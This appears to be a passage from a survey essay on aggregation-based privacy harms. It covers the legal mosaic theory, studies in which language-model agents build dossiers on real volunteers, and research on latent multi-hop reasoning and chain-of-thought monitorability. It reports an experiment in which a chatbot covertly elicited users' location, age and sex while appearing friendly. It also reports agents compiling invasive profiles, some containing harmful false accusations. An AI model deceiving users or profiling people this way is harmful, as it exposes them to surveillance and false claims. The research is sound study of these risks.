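In surveillance cases, the mosaic theory restrains the government instead of helping it, but critics there also complain that nobody can say where it stops. Writing after the Supreme Court's decision in *Jones*, Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts had until then examined a police investigation one step at a time. If an officer moved a stereo to read its serial number and then wrote the number down, a court would ask separately whether each act was a search. The investigation counted as a search only if at least one step did, a rule the mosaic theory abandoned.

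Kerr asked how long is too long, and showed that choosing a number of days would not settle the question. Suppose seven days of tracking a car counts as a search. Police track a suspect for five days, then track the same suspect for three more a few years later. They have eight days of data, but a court would have to decide whether the first five had expired. Police could also set a tracker to record one hour a day for 28 days, or to record a single position at midnight on the first of each month. If courts counted days, they would treat the second tracker as a month of surveillance, although it records only one position in that month.

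Kerr then asked which techniques count. A month of card payments, dialled numbers or visited websites can reveal as much about a person as a month of car journeys. If several techniques count, courts must decide whether to add them together, and how. He imagined six days of satellite tracking, three days of phone-tower records and one day of officers following the suspect, which could count as ten days or as six. Separate investigations raise the same problem. If state police track a car for five days and federal agents later track it for five more, neither has crossed the seven-day line alone.

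American courts often exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. If officers track a car for ten days without a warrant and see a crime on the second day, that observation was lawful when they made it but later became part of a search. Kerr saw no obvious answer to whether a jury could hear about it.

Ginsburg, Alito and Sotomayor had not agreed on a standard either. Alito relied on people's expectations of the police, which Kerr thought were a poor guide because most people have no idea what the police do and many learn about it from television. Under Alito's test, a popular drama about detectives with advanced equipment might reduce everybody's constitutional rights.

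Kerr argued that courts should rule each technique either always a search or never one, and leave finer distinctions to legislatures. A law can set an arbitrary limit, such as a number of days, and lawmakers can change it later. He pointed out that Congress passed a financial privacy law in 1978 after the Supreme Court refused to protect bank records. He feared that a vague constitutional rule would make lawmakers think the courts had dealt with the problem.

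Some defenders answered that judges apply vague standards all the time and would work out the details. Kerr replied that if experts on the Fourth Amendment could not say how the theory should work, judges were unlikely to do better, and that the technology would be obsolete before they finished. One scholar, Christopher Slobogin, did propose details in a draft statute that set different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, using limits such as twenty minutes and forty-eight hours. His draft shows that a workable rule about aggregation is possible, but Kerr could fairly note that it was a law for Congress to pass, not an interpretation of the Constitution.

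Judge Sentelle raised a more basic objection when the appeals court in Washington declined to rehear Jones's case. He reasoned that nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in a single trip on a public road, so nobody has one in many trips, because "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Paul Rosenzweig quoted this in Lawfare in 2017 while defending the theory. Sentelle was adding up legal protection, and the law can value each trip at zero for reasons unrelated to how much it reveals. As a claim about information, the argument would be wrong, because weak clues can combine into strong evidence. Sentelle therefore assumes that the law should protect only individual facts, which is the point in dispute.

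Gray and Citron (2013), in *A Shattered Looking Glass*, describe the alternative as an expectation of privacy in certain quantities of information, even when people have no such expectation in the individual pieces. A commentator for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called Kerr's objections forceful but thought some version of the theory would still be necessary, for much the same reason Alito gave in *Jones*.

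In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court later came close to Kerr's solution for phone location. That solution is harder to apply to the rest of Kerr's list. If courts decide that buying records, number-plate cameras and card payments are never searches, police may combine them without limit, but if courts decide that they always are, police will need a warrant for inquiries that reveal almost nothing.

### What a claim would have to name

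The reasoning in the secrecy cases has no natural limit because it applies to every fact. For any secret *S* and any harmless fact *f*, such as the opening time of a café, there could be another piece of information, *m*, that if *f* is true, then *S* is true. A spy might know, for example, that the café opens early only on days when an agent is due to meet a contact. Neither *f* nor *m* reveals the secret, but together they do. Since anyone can invent such an *m* for any fact, the possibility that *f* is the missing piece gives no reason to withhold *f* rather than any other fact.

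The claim is specific only when the agency says what *S* is, what the other pieces are, and who has them or could get them. A judge can then ask whether the pieces exist, whether they lead to the conclusion, and whether this document makes a difference. A 1982 case, as the Justice Department summarises it, meets this standard. The records concerned a few incidents and a small number of people. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that even with the names removed, the requester and others who knew about the incidents could readily identify the informant. *S* was the informant's identity, and the other pieces were these people's memories of the incidents.

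Even a claim as specific as this can justify withholding a lot. A judge in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* gave the example of Susan, who doesn't know that the FBI is investigating her but suspects that an acquaintance, John, is an informant. The law allows the FBI to treat some very sensitive records as though they did not exist, so it tells her that it has no records. Susan then asks for the notes that staff made while searching. The FBI can't deny having them, because everyone knows that such notes exist. It can't release the parts about John, and if it blacks them out and cites an open investigation, she learns that there is one. If the FBI refused only in cases like Susan's, a refusal would reveal that it had hidden records, so it also has to refuse when there are none. An earlier *Shapiro* ruling let it withhold the search records for 42 requests that had received the same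 "no records" reply.

### Trying the inference

Once an agency has named the pieces and the conclusion, somebody can try to derive the conclusion from the pieces. The FBI said it had done this in a test called Operation Mosaic. Its director, William Webster, published an article about the test in 1982, which the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). He described how people could combine innocuous records released under the Freedom of Information Act with other releases, or with what they already knew, to learn about sensitive sources and investigations.

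Outsiders have not been able to check the result. In *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki (2016) requested the FBI's records of the test and wrote that the bureau had never published any details or findings. The FBI replied that it had found no relevant documents. Ryan Shapiro also requested the records and sued. In 2019 the court ruled that the FBI had not adequately explained why files that seemed to match his request were irrelevant, or how it knew that it had destroyed others.

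A language model could make such a test cheaper and easier to repeat. A judge, or a special master with the right clearance, could give a model the public material and whatever else the agency thinks an adversary has, and ask it what follows, once with the disputed document and once without it. If the model reaches the secret only with the document, the agency has good evidence for its claim, and the judge can check the steps without having to trust the model. If it reaches the secret both times, the document adds little, which is roughly what *The Progressive* said about its article. The attempt without the document also helps catch a model that learned the secret in training or picked it up from a hint in the question.

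A success would show that the inference is possible, but the judge would still need evidence about how likely an adversary is to make it and how much damage would follow.

How much a model's failure proves depends on how often the model succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose a judge thinks an agency's claim is as likely to be sound as not, and the model never reaches the secret when the claim is unsound. If the model solves 80% of comparable cases with known answers, a failure lowers the chance that the claim is sound from 50% to 17%. If it solves only 20%, the chance falls only to 44%. The judge would therefore first need to test the model on known cases that resemble the disputed one. Even a good model can fail because the tester left out a piece of information that only a foreign service has.

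Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency has to justify withholding a document, and nobody has to prove that the document is safe. A failed attempt to derive the secret can't prove safety, but if the agency can't derive it from its own list of pieces, it hasn't justified withholding the document unless it has other evidence. Officials would object that a better model might succeed next year, when it would be too late to take the document back. That is a fair reason to run the test with the strongest model available. If it were also a reason to withhold the document whatever the result, it would be a reason to withhold every other document the agency holds.

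## The case that language models have made aggregation cheap

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that AI agents are eroding practical obscurity, which protected people because "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". Their argument requires only that a model find roughly what a skilled investigator would, at a small fraction of the price.

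Some of the same researchers report that models also find things that people miss. There is less evidence for this, partly because it is harder to get. Researchers can show that a model is cheaper than people just by comparing prices at equal accuracy, but they have to give people enough time to do their best before they can show that the model is more capable.

### Eight traits from Reddit comments

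The argument that language models have made aggregation cheap goes back at least to *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. They then asked nine language models to infer each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income.

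Labels written by members of the research team served as the answer key, and nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were right. The labelers read the profiles, wrote down every attribute they could infer, and rated from 1 to 5 how certain they were and how hard the inference had been. This took about 112 hours and produced 1,184 labels, of which the team used the 1,066 they were reasonably certain about. The labelers could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models had only the comments.

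GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched the label on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model would cost a hundredth as much as human readers and take 1/240 of the time. Their own readers had spent about thirteen minutes on each profile, so a model would need about three seconds.

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers, who could themselves be wrong. If GPT-4 and the readers both took a joke about being a plumber literally, the answer counted as correct. If GPT-4 noticed something the readers had missed, it got no credit because there was no label for it. So although the study could show a model doing the readers' work cheaply, it could hardly show one outperforming them.

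| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess matched the label |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

Accuracy was highest for sex and lowest for income, but some attributes are harder to guess than others. Sex has so few possible answers that a random guess would often be right, whereas the model had to name a location without a list of options, so 86% for location is the more impressive result. The income figure comes from only 40 labels. GPT-4 tended to guess a low income for people the readers had labelled as having none, and it reached 87% on income when allowed two guesses.

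### Invented people

Staab and colleagues released 525 synthetic examples instead of the Reddit profiles. The comments were already public, but a file linking each writer to an inferred age, income and home town would have exposed 520 people to the harm the study warned about. Withholding the profiles protected the writers, but it also prevented other researchers from testing newer models on the same people or checking the labels.

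In 2024 Yukhymenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Reddit study, tried to solve this with a larger synthetic dataset called SynthPAI. They gave language models invented identities, had them talk in imitation Reddit threads, and labelled the more than 7,800 resulting comments by hand. Human readers could barely tell the comments from real ones. Across 18 models, the synthetic comments led to the same conclusions as real data had.

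A convincing invented comment can still make its supposed author's traits easy to guess. A model told to write as a 47-year-old nurse may drop more hints about nursing than a real nurse would, and it may use the same stereotypes that another model uses to guess the writer's job. Real people also exaggerate, joke and change jobs, which can make them harder to profile. Scores on invented people are useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would be right about a real person.

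The same caution applies to an experiment in which Staab and colleagues instructed a chatbot to chat pleasantly while secretly working out where users lived and their age and sex. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played the users too, with instructions not to reveal these details. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time. For sex, the figure was 67.9%, not far above chance.

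### Starting from a name

In the Reddit study, somebody had already collected the comments. An investigator usually starts with a name, and finding the material takes much of the time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that both finds the material and analyzes it. Given a person's name and main affiliation, the agent searched the web, read pages and pictures, and kept a list of facts that it corrected as new evidence came in. They ran it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, checked every fact by hand, and gave human experts the same task.

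| Who searched | Facts found per person | Share correct | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |

The version using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3 a person. It was slower than the experts but found about 89 correct facts and 7 false ones, compared with the experts' 15 correct facts. The version using GPT-4.1 found more facts in total, but about 80 were correct and about 21 were false. All of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the results probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

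A profile with six times as many facts isn't necessarily six times as invasive, because the largest groups of facts concerned people's accomplishments and online accounts, which researchers usually want others to find. The experts may also have stopped once they had the essentials. GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning, but without the agent's software, was as accurate as the agent but found only 9 facts per person. The low price therefore depends on someone having built good software around the model, a cost the user pays once.

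The agent's clearest advantage in accuracy over the experts was in collecting photographs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% of the photographs it collected were genuine and showed the right person, compared with 40% for the experts. That figure doesn't measure how much photographs add to inferences about health or income, since a correctly matched portrait may reveal only a face.

Researchers, mostly at Harvard, had 465 people run a smartphone app called Priva-See, which sent their photographs, calendars, contacts and locations to a language model, much as an advertising company might. According to Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026), the model could often make accurate and invasive inferences about the users and people they knew, though it was sometimes wrong. Advertisers used to depend on structured records such as coordinates and purchase histories. A model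 that can interpret holiday photos and calendar entries gives them much more information to use.

Chen and colleagues also tried their agent on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent found 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers judged 92% of its facts correct. Three-quarters of the volunteers found that somebody had published information about them without their consent. One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. No single post was sensitive, but the agent used the pattern to infer the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all three.

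### Three professionals and an agent

On 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues published the most direct comparison of prices. Their agent writes a dossier on a person using only sources that anybody can query online. Antipov (2026) explains in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, that these include commercial databases as well as websites and public registers. The agent needs a name and enough detail to tell the person from others with the same name. The researchers have not released the agent, because of the risk of misuse.

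Three professional investigators, hired at an average of $72 an hour, tried to answer 88 intrusive questions about seven consenting volunteers, covering their family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. After about four hours per case, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, about one-eighteenth of the price.

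With an average budget of $70, the agent answered 78% of the questions correctly, including 15 that none of the investigators had answered. This is some evidence of greater ability as well as lower cost, but the investigators had stopped at about four hours and might have found some of those answers with more time. They also could not interview witnesses or visit places, as they would in ordinary work. However, they had AI tools too, so the agent was being compared with people who had already cut some of their costs.

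Seven people is a small sample, and questions about the same person are not independent, since one good source may answer several of them. The ratio could easily be wrong, but the argument about price would hardly change if the true figure were 9 instead of 18.

In the larger part of the study, the agent investigated about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read the whole dossier about themselves and filled in a questionnaire. According to Antipov, the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Readers rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. About 80% saw at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to find, and the median reader counted 11 surprises. Just over a quarter thought that disclosure could do serious harm.

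爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that in one case the agent worked out the dates of a volunteer's two romantic relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and had thought the affair was well hidden. Another volunteer's dossier gave a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, appeared nowhere online. Other dossiers mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution and a father's disappearance years before, which most of that volunteer's friends did not know about.

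The volunteers' median estimate of how long a person would need to produce something comparable was 30 hours. At the investigators' rate, that is about $2,200 of work for $100. This estimate is much less reliable than the comparison with professionals. Most people have never investigated anybody, and they may overestimate how long it takes to find something because they believed it was hidden. An experienced investigator might know where to look at once. But 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could do the job at all, so few of them can have thought they were reading the results of an ordinary web search.

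In the same questionnaire, 42% of the volunteers said that AI assistants should usually refuse requests to profile somebody, and 14% said that assistants should usually help.

### What a lower price changes

At $284 each, investigating all 10,000 people at the imaginary firm in the job-hunting example would cost $2.84 million and take 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for twenty investigators. No sensible employer would do it. At $16 each, it would cost $160,000 and need no investigators. An employer who thinks each early warning of a resignation is worth several thousand dollars might now consider it, though the law might still forbid it.

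The fall in price affects ordinary people most. A government or a newspaper would always have paid $284 to investigate a minister, so practical obscurity gave ministers little protection. It did protect people whose secrets are worth only $50 to a curious stranger, but at the new price it no longer does. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about people who post under pseudonyms.

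A hired investigator may also refuse to trace a client's former partner, or may remember the client if the police later ask. Models can refuse too, but those that Chen and colleagues tested seldom did. With web search switched on, five ordinary chatbots answered every request. When used in the researchers' agent, GPT-4o refused for 30% of people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each refused for only 3%. One model's refusal gives little protection if the user can switch to another that will comply at a similar price.

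In two studies, planting false information online did little to make people harder to investigate. Paleka and colleagues planted harmless false details about one volunteer, including an invented girlfriend. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring things, according to 爱范儿, and the girlfriend, the only decoy with any effect, added 5% to the cost. Chen and colleagues added misleading text to people's own pages and found almost no effect on any of four models. These studies tested only one volunteer and a few kinds of false text, so they aren't conclusive, and better decoys may exist. But a decoy has to fool an agent that compares many sources, most of which belong to other people.

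Low prices also help the people an agent profiles. Some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers used their results to ask websites to delete information, and got both the original pages and the copies removed. Few of them would have paid an investigator to find out what strangers could learn. The benefit is limited, though, because somebody still has to write to every website, and a website may refuse.

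People were aggregating personal information long before language models. Search engines made old newspapers easy to search, and the FBI had compiled its rap sheets by 1989. Those systems worked best with material that already had names, dates and fields. But much of what people reveal about themselves is in jokes, photographs and complaints about traffic, and until recently a person had to go through them.

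### One strong clue or several weak ones

Much of this evidence concerns how easily models can interpret text, which does not always involve aggregation. The best-known example in Staab and colleagues is a comment about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". That manoeuvre is particularly common in Melbourne, and GPT-4 inferred from this one clue that the writer lived there. A longer version of the example adds a remark about the price of a bra size and another about watching *Twin Peaks* after school, from which a model infers that the writer is a woman in her late forties. The resulting profile has three attributes, but each comes from its own clue, so none is a compositional inference.

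The difficulty ratings support the same conclusion. The readers gave 872 of the 1,184 labels, or 74%, one of the two easiest scores. Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, dates, ages, employers and similar details, then retested GPT-4 on the five attributes the tool covers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases, so many of those comments must have come close to stating the answer. It fell only from 69% to 62% on the hardest cases, but there were very few of those.

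Inferences drawn from single clues can still be combined. If half the people in a city of 5 million are women, that leaves 2.5 million candidates. If 8% of those are between 45 and 50, 200,000 remain. If one in a thousand of these does a particular job, 200 remain, and if one in 200 of those was born in a particular town, only one person fits. Each attribute alone fits many people, but together they identify one, provided that they are roughly independent.

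The inferred attributes also have to be correct. On the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 was right about location 86.2% of the time, sex 97.8%, age 78.3%, occupation 71.6% and place of birth 92.7%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right for only 44% of people. For the other 56%, the search would find nobody or the wrong person. A benchmark that scores each attribute separately therefore overstates the risk of a model identifying people, unless the model can check its answer against other sources.

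Agents can do that checking, and the agent studies contain better examples of aggregation. Discovering that two relationships overlapped requires the dates of both, and the volunteer with the weekly journey had never described it in a post. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate different kinds of finding, and the participants considered conclusions drawn from several sources more invasive than conclusions drawn from one. But we can't tell from the median of 11 surprises per dossier how many the agent pieced together and how many it found on a page that the volunteer had forgotten. Deleting a forgotten page may be enough if it states the secret, but if the secret follows from several harmless pages, the people running a website may see no reason to delete any of them.

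### Who volunteers

People who agree to be investigated are unlikely to be typical. Somebody hiding from a violent relative or concealing an affair has good reason to refuse, so the studies may miss the people whom a dossier could hurt most. Other biases overstate the risk. Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists for their main test because they leave an unusually full and tidy public record, and about half of all the participants were scholars. Chen and colleagues regard their results as a probable upper limit. An agent would presumably find less about a retired bricklayer with no social media accounts, though relatives and local newspapers also publish information about people.

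Only 89 of Paleka and colleagues' roughly 140 volunteers read the whole dossier and answered the questions. The others may have found its 12,800 words accurate but dull, or they may have found them upsetting. These two reasons for dropping out would bias the average score in different directions.

Asking the volunteers themselves is still much better than asking outside readers, as the Reddit study did, because people generally know where they live and who their relatives are. They are less reliable about anything embarrassing, and a volunteer who denies a true finding makes the agent seem less accurate than it was. A score of 8.2 out of 10 reflects an impression of the whole document and doesn't mean that 82% of its statements are true.

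The comparison with professional investigators depends less on whether the volunteers were typical. The investigators and the agent worked on the same seven people, so an unusually large online record would have helped both. It might have helped the agent more, since the agent can read everything, which a person can't do in four hours. For someone with a thin record, neighbours may remember the answers, and an investigator could phone them.

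### Confident mistakes

Ninety-seven percent of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossier. Antipov reports that a closer check of 20 dossiers found about 3% of the statements to be false, while another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted. In one dossier, the agent identified a cat whose family had made it a Facebook page as the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career.

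Although an error rate of 3% is low for an investigation, it is high for an accusation. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused serious harm. At these rates, a dossier of 300 statements would contain about 9 false ones, and about one of those could cause serious harm. A reader who has just confirmed a dozen details, such as a school and an old address, will be inclined to believe that one too.

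The rate also varies in ways a user might not notice. In one category of personal information that Chen and colleagues tested, the agent was right every time with GPT-4o but 21% of the time with GPT-4.1. Both models came from the same company and ran in the same software, and a user who saw only the overall scores would not have expected so large a gap.

Low prices also make mistakes more common by changing who gets investigated. Suppose an agent judges correctly whether someone is job-hunting 90% of the time, both for job-hunters and for everyone else. When investigations are expensive, the firm investigates only 20 people it already suspects, half of whom are job-hunting. The agent flags 9 of the 10 job-hunters and wrongly flags 1 of the other 10 people, so 90% of the people it flags are job-hunting.

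When investigations are cheap, the firm investigates all 10,000. The agent correctly flags 180 of the 200 job-hunters, but also 980 of the 9,800 others. Now only 16% of the people it flags are job-hunting, although the agent's error rates haven't changed. Some of the 980 may lose a promotion because they were flagged. They have no secret, so a privacy rule that covers only true disclosures wouldn't protect them.

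False inferences can be caught by checking them, but checking is still expensive. Chen and colleagues had to verify about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, and they say this is why they studied only 30 people. The $16 spent to match the investigators' score did not cover checking which answers were wrong. A newspaper or court that needed to know would have to hire someone for a few hours, which would erase much of the saving. An employer who just wants a shorter list of candidates can skip the checking, and a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a dossier.

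## Why written intermediate steps help a model combine facts

Some inferences have to happen in order. To find out the job of the lunch guest in the expense report, an assistant needs the guest's name from the calendar before it can search the contacts. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the item that links the two facts, here Jason M., the bridge entity. Language models have usually answered such questions much better when they wrote down the bridge entity first.

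### Why one pass may not be enough

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed series of calculations called layers, and results move only from earlier layers to later ones. In a 30-layer model, for example, the name Jason M. might emerge at layer 20, while the model looks up people's jobs in layers 10 to 18. The model would then have the name too late to look up his job in those layers.

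Writing the name down solves this. Once the model has written "The lunch was with Jason M.", the name goes in at the first layer when the model computes the next token, as if the user had typed it. The model can then use all 30 layers to find the job. Longer chains work the same way, with each written result becoming the input to the next lookup.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a formal limit. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without an intermediate step that people can read. Any reasoning that needs a longer series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. The paper calculates upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. An upper bound rules out longer computations without readable steps, but it doesn't show that a model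 can do any particular shorter one. The limit also depends on the model's design, and some new designs might let models do much more reasoning between written words. For this reason, Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a version of the measure that AI companies could publish.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, tested whether models could combine two facts without writing any intermediate steps. They made up 693 sets of three names. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, meaning they trained finished models further.

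For 450 of the sets, the training included the combined question, about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, with answers that spelled out the steps and answers that did not, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 sets, the models saw only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined question for the test. Since the people were fictional, no model could have memorised the answers from the internet.

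All four models learned the separate facts perfectly. On the 243 new questions, they did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once. When answering at once, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, got none of the questions right and gave the correct answer hardly more probability than a random one.

The same model could answer some of the questions without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, but it failed to join facts it had learned separately. In a later version of the paper, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues found that it could sometimes do this too. They taught it one invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on its existing knowledge of who created Scala. The model answered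 about 20% of these combined questions without written steps. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so it joined roughly a third of the pairs it could have joined.

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the bridge entity was in the wrong form for the second lookup. A model that learns that Russ's spouse is Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, but to recall where Hay was born, it has to use "Hay" as a starting point. The internal pattern that leads the model to output a name may not work well for looking up facts about that person.

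Later experiments support this. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traced some failures to the upper layers. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to output it and did not reason from it. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) trained models on artificial data and found that adding examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself was enough for the models to start combining facts they had learned separately.

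The most direct evidence comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), which tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without written steps, the models correctly answered 51% to 55% of questions that required combining two facts already stored in them. After fine-tuning replaced the first fact, for example by changing a person's nationality, the models could state the new fact almost every time but answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on it. They often named the new country when asked for its head of state. Shi then changed the training so that the model's internal pattern for "her country" matched its pattern for processing the word "Japan", and the score rose to between 62% and 71%. The models could already combine facts, but ordinary fine-tuning had stored the new fact in a form that the second lookup couldn't use.

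The original result is therefore a poor guide to privacy, because an assistant that reads somebody's mail has the facts in its prompt and hasn't learned them by fine-tuning. Even the models of 2024 could sometimes combine facts in a prompt without writing out intermediate steps. Irrelevant material, which makes up most of a real inbox, was the bigger obstacle. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained distracting premises.

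### What newer models can do unaided

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) tested larger models on real facts. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to reply immediately, and Greenblatt chose questions for which the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

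| Model | Two linked facts | Three linked facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four linked facts, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from runs in which Greenblatt added meaningless text after the question. Without that text, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two facts and 18% on three. Its reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, but saw a small chance that some reasoning had gone unreported, which would make the scores too high.

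Greenblatt also put the facts in the prompt, as tables listing every possible answer to each step. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 linked two or three facts correctly every time and four facts more than 75% of the time. Matching entries in a table is easier than realising that "lunch w/ J." in a calendar refers to someone in the contacts. Still, the tables were full of irrelevant rows, so irrelevant material evidently hindered Opus 4.5 less than it hindered the models that Guo and colleagues tested.

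Small models remain much weaker. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models that had to work out one person's birth year through a second person, without naming the second person. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% accuracy, and it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

The strongest models have improved further since Greenblatt's test, at least in mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Searching somebody's calendar is a different task, but it also requires a model to hold an intermediate result and build on it.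 OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect further improvement, because models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, as do models with certain design changes.

### Hints that combine during training

A model can also combine facts before anyone asks it a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact that had been removed from its training data if hints remained in other documents. They gave five well-known cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions from these cities to others. They used only comparison cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single statement would reveal much, and added small errors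 to the distances.

The training data never named the hidden cities. Yet when asked what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. In a multiple-choice test about food, where the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right dish an average probability of 57%.

In another test, the hints were coin flips. Some models saw a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others saw one that landed heads 80% of the time. One flip is weak evidence of which coin a model saw, since heads is only 1.14 times as likely with the 80% coin as with the 70% coin. The researchers calculated that telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not good at stating the exact percentage, but those that had seen the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher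 probability than those that had seen the 70% coin. The researchers could tell from these probabilities alone which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

Both this task and the one behind the two-hop curse required models to combine separate pieces of training data. The results probably differ because the combining had to happen at different times. Each distance adjusted the model's estimate of City 50337's location, so training gradually produced a single location that fitted them all. Training on Balesni and colleagues' separate facts did not reward the model for connecting Russ with Showing, so it had to make that connection while answering. The food question did need a second fact, but the model already knew it, as with the creator of Scala.

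Putting the same hints in the prompt didn't work nearly as well. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both the city and coin tasks when given up to 200 hints, again without written reasoning.

Removing the one sentence that states a secret from a model's training data may therefore not be enough to protect privacy. But each hidden city had 5,045 hints, all similar in form and about a place the model already knew well. Few private individuals have left thousands of consistent hints about one fact, and in ordinary training data those hints would be mixed with billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable on harder tasks, such as working out which two mathematical functions had produced a list of numbers, and they thought it unlikely that the models of the time would show it where safety was at stake. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, though, and *Out-of-Context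 Abduction* (2025) describes another form of the ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about data they see later.

### Chains and separate clues

When every step depends on the one before, mistakes accumulate. If each of four steps is right 90% of the time, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, the chain succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Eight such steps would succeed 43% of the time. In the expense report, if the assistant matches the lunch guest to the wrong Jason, everything it infers from the contact card is wrong too.

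A single mistake matters less when separate clues point to the same conclusion. Suppose an assistant reads four independent clues, again with 90% reliability, and any three are enough to reach the conclusion. It will read at least three correctly 95% of the time. If any two are enough, it will succeed 99.6% of the time. The search for non-compete law still suggests job-hunting even if the assistant has confused two people called Jason.

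Writing out the steps can make a chain of inferences more likely to succeed, because the model can reread earlier steps and correct them. If checking fixed half of the mistakes, each step's reliability would rise from 90% to 95%, and a chain of four would succeed 81% of the time. Checking can also fail, because a model may treat an earlier mistake as fact, and the clues it reads afterwards are then no longer independent.

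Greenblatt's scores fall faster than they would if the model were equally likely to make a mistake at each link. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two linked facts corresponds to about 77% per link, which would give 46% for three links and 36% for four. It scored 34% on three and close to zero on four. The comparison is rough because the questions of different lengths were not otherwise matched, but it fits the idea that the model runs out of layers as well as making mistakes.

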